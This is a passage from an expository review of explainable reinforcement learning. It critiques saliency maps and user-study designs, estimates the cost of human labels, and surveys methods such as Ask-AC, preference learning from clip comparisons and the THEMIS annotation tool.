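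A third hypothesis was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, since enemies seemed brighter on the map when they came close. When the researchers moved the enemies, their brightness was almost unrelated to their distance from the agent, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but do not explain it. Their experiments cover only two games and one training algorithm, and the results are mostly evidence against people's interpretations of the maps, not against the maps themselves. An agent might really have learned to aim only at tunnels on the right, in which case uneven highlighting would accurately reflect its policy, but nobody could learn that from the map alone.

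Later methods tried to make the maps more selective. SARFA, for example, aims to highlight only what is specific and relevant to the chosen action. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, gave people SARFA maps of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man and asked which of four goals each agent was pursuing. The participants were right 22.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

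### Hiding the explanation from some people

Simulatability has to be tested with people, and some of them must not see the explanation. In the simplest design, participants look at states from the agent's games and predict its next action. The researchers decide at random who also sees the agent's phrase. For the grid agent with six actions, invented results might look like this:

| How the prediction is made | Correct (%) |
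|---|---|
| Random guess | 17 |
| Always naming the agent's most common action | 40 |
| People who see the state only | 55 |
| People who see the state and a phrase from another moment | 52 |
| People who see the state and the agent's own phrase | 70 |

People reach 55% by looking at the board alone and 70% when they also have the phrase, so the phrase adds 15 points, a third of the gap between 55% and perfect prediction. Comparing 70% with random guessing would overstate the gain as 53 points. The group with borrowed phrases shows that the gain comes from the phrase's content and not just from closer concentration, which any text might prompt.

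The number of people matters more than the number of questions, because one person's answers tend to be similar. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two groups of 30 has a standard error of about 4 points, and a 15-point gain is convincing. With eight people in each group, the standard error is 7.5 points and the same gain is borderline.

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) list the weaknesses of asking participants to predict the agent's next action. The action may be easy to guess, one action reveals little about a task that takes thousands, and an explanation that names the action gives the answer away. They suggest also asking about the agent's goal, or which change to the state would make it act differently. On the grid, participants might choose which of three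 changes would alter the agent's action: moving the log closer, closing the door or removing a hazard. Choosing correctly requires some idea of what the agent's decision depends on.

The user study in *ReShap* addresses a narrower question. Qian and colleagues showed 50 people a decision tree distilled from a Ms. Pac-Man agent and four game states, and asked which action the tree would choose in each state. They also recorded response times and asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They chart the answers and ratings but don't give an overall accuracy or average rating in the text, and they conclude that the method preserves comprehension and trust.

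That conclusion is stronger than the study design supports. Every participant had the tree, so the study cannot show how much it helped. Answers were also marked correct if they matched the tree, rather than the original agent. If people follow a tree correctly 90% of the time and the tree agrees with the agent in 78% of states, as in the Lunar Lander example, they will predict the agent only about 70% of the time. The four questions list values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree first tests feature 13, so participants may have worked from a different tree. The features also have no names, because a network extracted them from the screen. Following a rule such as "feature 13 is above 0.81" to the correct action tests how carefully participants read the tree more than how well they understand it.

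In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) try to evaluate interpretability without human participants, since user studies are costly. They write each policy out as a plain program with no loops or hidden operations. They use the time it takes to compute an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

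One of their programs drives an underpowered car up a hill. It computes a score for each of three actions from the car's position and speed. At position −0.5 and speed 0.01, the scores are

left: 0.969 × (−0.5) − 30.830 × 0.01 + 0.575 = −0.22

no push: −0.205 × (−0.5) + 22.592 × 0.01 − 0.63 = −0.30

right: −0.763 × (−0.5) + 8.237 × 0.01 + 0.054 = 0.52

so the car pushes right. A patient person can do this by hand, which is not true of a large network.

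Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 simple policies to imitate larger networks, and measured a selection of them in this way. Decision trees were quick to compute because each decision uses only one path through the tree. But when measured by size, a small network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. In Lunar Lander, the policy could be simplified up to a point without reducing reward, and only fairly simple policies solved Pong. None of the simplified policies solved Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers. These results are good evidence against a fixed trade-off between simplicity and performance.

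These measures are weaker evidence about understanding. Kohler and colleagues checked that their measures agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier than equations, but they ran no user study themselves. Program length also doesn't reflect what the variables mean. "The left flag is more than 15 pixels away" and "feature 13 is above 0.81" need about the same computation, but a reader can learn about the game only from the first. People contribute named concepts, so these measures could miss much of the benefit of human input.

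### Finding faults and judging updates

To test whether an explanation is useful, researchers can plant a fault in an agent and see who finds it. On the grid, they might train an agent only on boards where the log lies on the left, so that it learns to go left instead of looking for the log. Participants get 15 minutes to inspect its runs on those boards and choose the fault from four options. Half of them also see the agent's phrases.

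Suppose 18 of the 24 people given phrases find the fault, compared with 10 of the 24 without them. Guessing would produce about six correct answers in each group. The researchers should compare the share of each group that has found the fault by each minute, since an average time would leave out everyone who failed. They should also test people on agents without a fault. If people given phrases report faults in half of those agents too, the phrases have made them more suspicious, not better at diagnosis.

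The Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues comes close to this design. They trained agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. The last of these is much like an agent with a planted fault. Each of 100 online participants answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, then rated how well they had understood that explanation.

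| Explanation | Goal identified (%) | Goal identified when "very confident" (%) | Understanding, own rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0 | 60.3 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9 | 35.5 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7 | 20.8 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5 | 24.4 | 3.23 |

People did clearly better than guessing on all four goals only when they saw the video. The reward forecast helped them identify the agent that tried to die, which they did 50.5% of the time, because that agent was the only one that expected negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal, and people most often mistook the agent that tried to die for one that was eating dots.

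The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show what people would have inferred from the game screen alone. The video also has an advantage that has little to do with explanation, because it shows the agent playing. Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious about short sentences. "Move left" is easy to read, and people felt they understood it almost as well as the video, but they learned hardly anything from it about what the agent was trying to achieve.

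People who train an agent also have to judge whether their feedback improved it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this with 280 participants and an agent that collected coloured balls while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then selected the pre-trained policy that best matched the corrections. One group received the new policy automatically, with only a notice. The others watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. The comparison used the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board on which the two policies' scores differed most.

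The new policy was often worse. It improved the average score over 18 boards in only 65% of cases in the group that received it automatically. When an update was harmful, people who saw the board with the largest difference correctly rejected it 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected did so 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. They had watched the agent improve on that board and assumed that it had improved elsewhere.

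At the end, participants could play a round for a bonus or let their agent play it. The group that had seen the largest differences delegated most often, although its lead over two of the other three groups could be due to chance. It was the only group in which people who delegated had clearly better agents than people who played the round themselves. The group's final agents scored 9.77 on average, compared with 8.11 for the group whose updates were automatic.

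The main result is large enough to take seriously, but Solomon and colleagues appear to have treated each person's five choices as independent, which makes the result seem more statistically certain than it is. The method also uses the true reward to find the most revealing board. Outside an experiment, people often give feedback because they lack a reliable reward.

Satisfaction ratings would not have shown any of this. On a seven-point scale, people gave the corrected board 4.98 and the most revealing board 4.90. They also said the corrected board showed more clearly how their feedback had changed the agent. This was true, but the board did not help them judge the agent as a whole. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people rated the reward forecast lowest, although it was the second most accurate.

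Ratings are still common evidence. *CausalXRL* (2026) assesses explainability by asking whether people agree that the explanations helped them understand the agents, and reports an average of 4.63 for one kind of explanation. Gyevnar and Towers accept such ratings as a record of what people prefer, but not as proof that an explanation works. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a study from outside reinforcement learning, uses a better method. It randomly assigned people to receive different explanations of house-price estimates or none, tested their understanding, and let them choose whether they or the AI would estimate a price. Only explanations that gave ranges of values rather than single points significantly improved both understanding and trust, with trust measured by people's choices.

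### Performance and understanding in the same agent

Testing the claim that human knowledge improves both performance and explainability requires training the same kind of agent with and without human input, then measuring each agent's return and how well people understand it. No published study appears to have done this. Most user studies of explanations use an agent that has already been trained, and most studies of human input measure only performance or ask for ratings. For example, *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) asked people who had trained an agent to rate how well it followed their intentions, how well it did the task and how stressful the training was. A high rating for following intentions doesn't show that people understand the agent, because they can recognise that it does what they wanted without being able to predict what it will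 do in a new situation.

The closest study is *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023), which defined concepts for the board game Connect 4, such as blocking an opponent's win or controlling the centre. A network learned to match each move with a sentence built from these concepts. During training, the agent received extra reward for moves that matched a useful concept. Afterwards, the same network provided the sentences as explanations, for example that a move in column 4 creates three in a row.

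With the extra reward from the concepts, the agent needed about 200,000 fewer training samples to reach a similar win rate to an agent without it. To test whether the sentences also helped people, 75 participants each played three scored games before watching a trained agent play and three after. Those who saw the concept sentences improved more than those who saw no explanation, only the agent's move, or the estimated value of each move. In Lunar Lander, with 105 participants, the full sentences were too repetitive, and people did significantly better with a version that dropped the less urgent concepts and grouped repeated steps. The concepts gave the Lunar Lander agent no gain over an existing reward written by experts.

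This is evidence that one set of human concepts can benefit both an agent and its users. But Das and colleagues measured how well people played the game, not whether they could predict the agent or find its faults. The sentences come from a separate network that receives the board before and after the move, so another agent that made the same move would get the same explanation, even if it had never trained on the concepts. The sentences may therefore teach Connect 4 well but reveal little about why this agent plays as it does.

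A direct test could compare two crafting agents, both trained on demonstrations and reward, with instructions added for only one. People would predict the moves of both, and half of those assigned to the agent with instructions would not see its text. Invented results show why the hidden text matters:

| Agent's training | Success on unseen crafts (%) | Correct predictions, text hidden (%) | Correct predictions, text shown (%) |
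|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and reward | 50 | 55 | – |
| Demonstrations, instructions and reward | 65 | 60 | 70 |

Instructions raise the agent's success rate by 15 points here. They also improve predictions of its behaviour by 5 points among people who cannot see the text, perhaps because a more competent agent wanders less. Seeing the text improves predictions by another 10 points. Without the group that could not see it, the researchers would credit the text with the full 15-point improvement in prediction. They would still have to replace the phrases and check whether the agent's behaviour changes, since people can predict well from text that accompanies the agent's moves without influencing them.

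## Planning the human effort

Training an agent on human input and testing it with people both take hours of people's time, which a team has to plan for. Several methods are meant to reduce those hours, but most studies count labels or game steps instead of the time people spend, so the time saved is often less than the published results imply.

### Estimating the cost

For most kinds of input, a rough estimate is

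cost = N / (1 − r) × t × w + F

N is the number of usable items, r is the share of items the team expects to reject, t is the time per item and w is the hourly wage. F covers fixed costs, such as building the interface, buying equipment and teaching people the task. An item might be a game, a box around an object or a comparison of two clips. Experts earn a higher wage. The time per item includes the time people need to understand the situation, which can be longer than the time they need to answer.

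For *Ask Your Humans*, Chen and colleagues used the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to collect 5,601 crafting games with 35,901 instructions, about 6.4 per game. They paid $0.65 for each three-to-four-minute assignment, or $9.75 to $13 an hour. New workers played two short games per assignment and returning workers played one longer game, so the total pay was between about $1,800 and $3,600, or 5 to 10 cents per instruction. Harder crafts took more effort, with an average of 3.7 instructions for a one-step craft and 8.8 for a five-step craft.

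They also had to control quality. They accepted only workers from English-speaking countries with an approval rate above 95%. Even so, some workers wrote too few instructions because they wanted to finish quickly, and others described single key presses. The interface made these workers redo the level, and the researchers read through the instructions before paying. They gave no sample instructions, so that workers would not copy the format, and used a stir-fry recipe to show the right level of detail. (One table in the paper lists 6,322 games and does not explain the difference. If the researchers discarded the other 721, they lost 11% of the games.)

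Suppose another team wants 2,800 usable games of this kind and expects to reject 10%, so it collects 3,111. The time per game comes from the study, and the other figures are invented.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Players' pay | 3,111 games × 3.5 minutes × $12 an hour | $2,178 |
| Crowdsourcing site's fee | 20% of the pay | $436 |
| Checking the games | 3,111 games × 20 seconds × $40 an hour | $691 |
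| Building and testing the interface | 80 hours × $40 an hour | $3,200 |
| Total | | $6,505 |

The interface costs more than the players. Collecting twice as many games would raise the total cost by only 51%, and collecting a tenth as many would lower it by only 46%. Collecting less data is therefore a poor way to save money once the team has decided to build its own interface.

It is harder to know how many games to collect. When Chen and colleagues trained on 75%, 50% and 25% of their data, results varied more between runs, but performance fell markedly only at 25%, and only on the hardest crafts. This suggests that half the games would have been enough for crafts the agent had practised, but the instructions helped most on crafts it had not. In a separate test on three-step crafts without reward, success rose from 5% with about 20 demonstrations per craft to 47% with about 40 (an average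 of three runs that differed widely), and to 74% with the full 300 to 500. The first 40 games cost at most $26 and the full set about $260. A sensible plan is to collect data in batches, train on each larger set, and stop when success on unseen tasks levels off.

### What a reason adds to a label

Marking the important objects makes each label take longer, but the agent may need fewer labels. In EXPAND's half-hour sessions on the driving game, trainers gave an average of 2,405 plain labels or 2,026 labels with boxes around the important objects, so a label with boxes took 19% longer. Guan and colleagues conclude that the boxes add little effort.

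It is unclear from the paper whether the 2,026 labels are separate judgements. One label every 0.9 seconds for half an hour is implausibly fast for someone also checking boxes. The software applied each input to every frame shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier, so the counts are probably of frames. The trainers had about five minutes for each recording of up to 1,000 frames. At that pace, the video shows 3.3 frames a second and each input covers about six frames. The 2,026 labels would then come from roughly 340 inputs, one every five seconds. A team that budgeted 0.9 seconds per judgement would therefore run out of time.

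The 19% still holds if inputs covered the same number of frames in both conditions. EXPAND reached near-optimal play with 35% fewer labels on two other tasks, so total labelling time might fall by about 23%. This is a rough guess because a program, not a person, gave the labels on those tasks.

The boxes also took trainers little effort because an object detector drew them. Guan and colleagues did not time trainers drawing every box by hand, so the time the detector saved is unknown. A team whose objects no detector recognises will probably need much more effort.

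### Asking only when the agent is uncertain

A person who constantly supervises an agent spends much of that time on moves the agent would have got right anyway. *Ask-AC* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lets the agent decide when to ask for advice. At each step, a small network determines whether the agent asks for advice or acts on its own. If the agent asks, the advisor names an action and the agent carries it out. Training then makes the agent more likely to choose that action in that state and less likely to ask there again.

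By itself, this would eventually stop the agent from asking at all, even after the task had changed. Ask-AC therefore also compares the agent's predicted returns with the actual ones. After each round of play, it finds the states with the largest errors and trains the agent to ask in them. The number of these states is

k = δ · n · (1 − β) · L / W

where n is the number of states in the round, L is the average squared error, and W is a running average of L that includes the latest round. In one of the published set-ups, β is 0.9, δ is 0.1 and n is 2,048. If the error is steady, k is 21. If the error suddenly grows tenfold, W rises to 1.9 times its old value and k rises to 108, so the agent soon starts asking again.

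Liu and colleagues tested Ask-AC on eight simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and finding a key. They counted the requests an agent made before it matched the best return of an agent without advice. For every 100 requests under constant supervision, Ask-AC needed 11.5 and a simpler rule needed 21.7. The simpler rule asks whenever the policy gives no action a clearly higher probability than the others. The 11.5 is an average over two learning algorithms, but the rival methods used only one. For that algorithm, the figures in their table average 10.5 for Ask-AC and 17.6 for the simpler rule. Most of the reduction in requests therefore comes from asking selectively, whichever rule is used, and the simpler rule is a reasonable first choice for a team that can tune its threshold.

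The advisor in these tests was a trained agent that answered instantly, whereas a person has to look at the situation first. If a person needs one second per step when already watching but three seconds when interrupted, 11.5 requests take as long as watching 34.5 steps. The saving then falls from 88% to 65%, and the person still has to be available.

Cases the agent is unsure about may also be hard for people. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) found this outside reinforcement learning, in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*. They used a simple classifier that learned to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year, and repeatedly asked online workers about the case it was least sure of. Workers who saw only the person's details were right 66.7% of the time when the classifier was new, but only 54.2% of the time, close to chance, once it had learned from 200 correct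 labels. A team that asks people only about uncertain cases should expect more wrong answers as training goes on.

### Showing teachers the model's reasons

Ghai and colleagues mainly studied whether explanations help the people who teach a model. They divided 36 workers into three equal groups. One group saw only the case, another also saw the classifier's prediction, and the third saw both, plus a bar chart of the five features that most influenced the prediction. Every worker labelled 20 cases for a new classifier and 20 for a trained one.

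| Workers saw | Workers right: new / trained (%) | Workers agreed with the classifier: new / trained (%) | Classifier's gain from 20 labels: new / trained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case only | 66.7 / 54.2 | 55.0 / 47.9 | 13.7 / 0.1 |
| The case and the prediction | 62.1 / 58.8 | 58.3 / 55.8 | 11.7 / 0.2 |
| The case, the prediction and the reasons | 63.3 / 55.0 | 62.9 / 60.0 | 11.8 / −0.2 |

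Workers who saw the reasons agreed with the classifier most often, but their labels were no more accurate and the classifier learned no more from them. With twelve people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit. Still, its results do not support Qing and colleagues, who recommend this approach as an efficient way to learn from limited human feedback.

*Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) also found that explanations helped people adjust their trust to the quality of the model and led them to give richer feedback. But the explanations anchored people's judgement to the model's and added to their mental workload. I would show explanations to teachers only if the training method can use the richer feedback, for example a remark that the model relies on the wrong feature. If it accepts only "right" or "wrong", the extra reading brings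 little benefit.

### Comparing clips instead of demonstrating

Comparisons like those behind T-REX can also reduce how much people need to label. Christiano and colleagues popularised training on comparisons of short clips in 2017. Zhang and Kashima (2023), in *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning*, report that agents in the 2017 study solved tasks without a reward function while people labelled less than 1% of their interactions. People can label so little because the reward model scores the rest of the agent's experience.

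Each comparison conveys very little, because the person does not indicate which moment made one clip better. Zhang and Kashima try to infer this. Their method describes each state s by a list of numbers e(s), gives it a weight w(s), and scores a clip by

G = θ · Σ w(s) e(s)

where θ is a list of learned coefficients. Besides fitting the choices between clips, training pushes the weights towards zero and keeps those of neighbouring states similar, so each score depends on a few short stretches of play. Someone who wants to know what the reward model has learned can look at those stretches first.

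To test the weights, the researchers removed the highest-weighted states from expert demonstrations and trained a clone on the rest. On three of four simulated robots, removing 10% of the data this way clearly worsened the clone's performance, while removing 40% at random did not. In the space-combat game BeamRider, they inspected the top state from each of 60 clips and judged about three-quarters to be important, such as the moment an enemy appears. The rest showed empty space or a flickering screen. The agents scored higher than with an ordinary reward model on 9 of 17 data sets.

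This is good evidence that comparisons can reveal which moments matter for a task, but it doesn't show that the method saves human effort. Qing and colleagues credit the method with high explainability from "minimal human annotation", although a program computed all the labels from the true reward. Each task used 5,000 pairs of clips with three labels per pair, which would take people about 21 hours at five seconds per label.

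Two later methods use the importance of each state to learn more from the same comparisons. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, estimate this importance with a network that predicts what happens next, and report faster learning and better final policies. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives more weight to steps that resemble expert demonstrations. This method outperformed earlier ones that combine demonstrations with comparisons, but it requires people to provide both.

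### Asking yes-or-no questions about subtasks

Breaking a task into simple questions can reduce the skill that labellers need. *Perceiving the World* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) does this for text-based cooking games. One set of questions covers which subtasks the agent can start now. For instance, it can get the apple but cannot dice it yet. Another covers which actions are relevant to the chosen subtask. The answers break the task into parts and rule out useless actions.

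In Qing and colleagues' description, people answer these questions only before reinforcement learning begins, and only for simple games. A network learns from their answers, and its weights then stay fixed while the agent practises harder games. Labellers need not play well, because they can label recordings of imperfect or even random play. They also have less to do than the number of questions suggests, because one tick on a list usually answers a dozen of them. On average, a simple game has 12.4 possible subtasks per step, of which 1.1 are available.

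Xu and colleagues report much better sample efficiency on the harder games. Sample efficiency counts the agent's steps, not the labellers' hours, so the amount of human effort saved remains unmeasured. Wrong answers from the network can also send the agent after a pointless subtask, so the agent has to pick another one if it does not finish within a time limit.

### Letting AI models write the labels

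AI models are the main recent substitute for human labellers, but whether using one is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the job. LICORICE's key-and-door task needed only 3,600 answers, which a person could give in two hours at two seconds each. GPT-4o would save that time, but its labels cut the agent's reward to 83% of the maximum, from 99% with perfect labels. The improvement from using a person would be well worth two hours' pay, even if they made a few mistakes.

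At the other extreme, the robot model ERVLA used nearly a million labelled trajectories. Labelling a million trajectories by hand, at one minute each, would take one person about eight years of full-time work. At this scale, the realistic options are machine-written labels or no labels.

Machine-written labels still need checking. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a team should check a random sample of about

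n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

If a team expects 10% of the labels to be wrong and accepts a margin of error of 3 percentage points, it has to check 384 labels, which takes just over an hour at ten seconds each. Each kind of label needs its own sample, because a model can label one kind well and another badly, as the *PRO-Step* audit found.

Even if the language model made few errors, not all of the content would be human knowledge. People still choose and define the concepts and, in most of the robot studies, demonstrate the task. But a robot trained on reasons that the model wrote may explain itself fluently in terms that no demonstrator had in mind. If the purpose is to capture why experts act as they do, it is better to spend the money on asking the experts.

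### Shared tools

Existing software can reduce the setup work. THEMIS (Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos, 2026) is a free system for training agents on people's comparisons of video clips. It supports more than 200 common test environments, including Atari games and BabyAI. It turns recorded play into clips, shows them to people on a website, collects their choices and trains the reward model. Researchers can limit how many answers each person gives, set how many people see each pair of clips, and have the system choose the pairs for which its reward networks' predictions differ most.

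In a load test with 1,000 simulated users, the website's median response time stayed below 0.1 seconds at full load. A suitable rented server costs 15 to 18 cents an hour, which is negligible compared with paying 1,000 people. The larger saving is in development. If a tool like this cut the 80 hours of interface work in the budget above to 20, it would save $2,400, more than the players' total pay. THEMIS would need changes to suit that project, because it collects choices between clips, not typed instructions. Teams still have to recruit people, explain the task and pay them.

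THEMIS includes three standard methods for adding explanations to the clips before people choose between them. Chouliaras and colleagues report that using these methods made the experiments take longer without changing the results. But in their training experiments, programs supplied all the preferences by always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. The explanations could not affect these choices, so the experiments cannot show whether explanations would help a human teacher notice a fault or only make that person more likely to agree with the agent.
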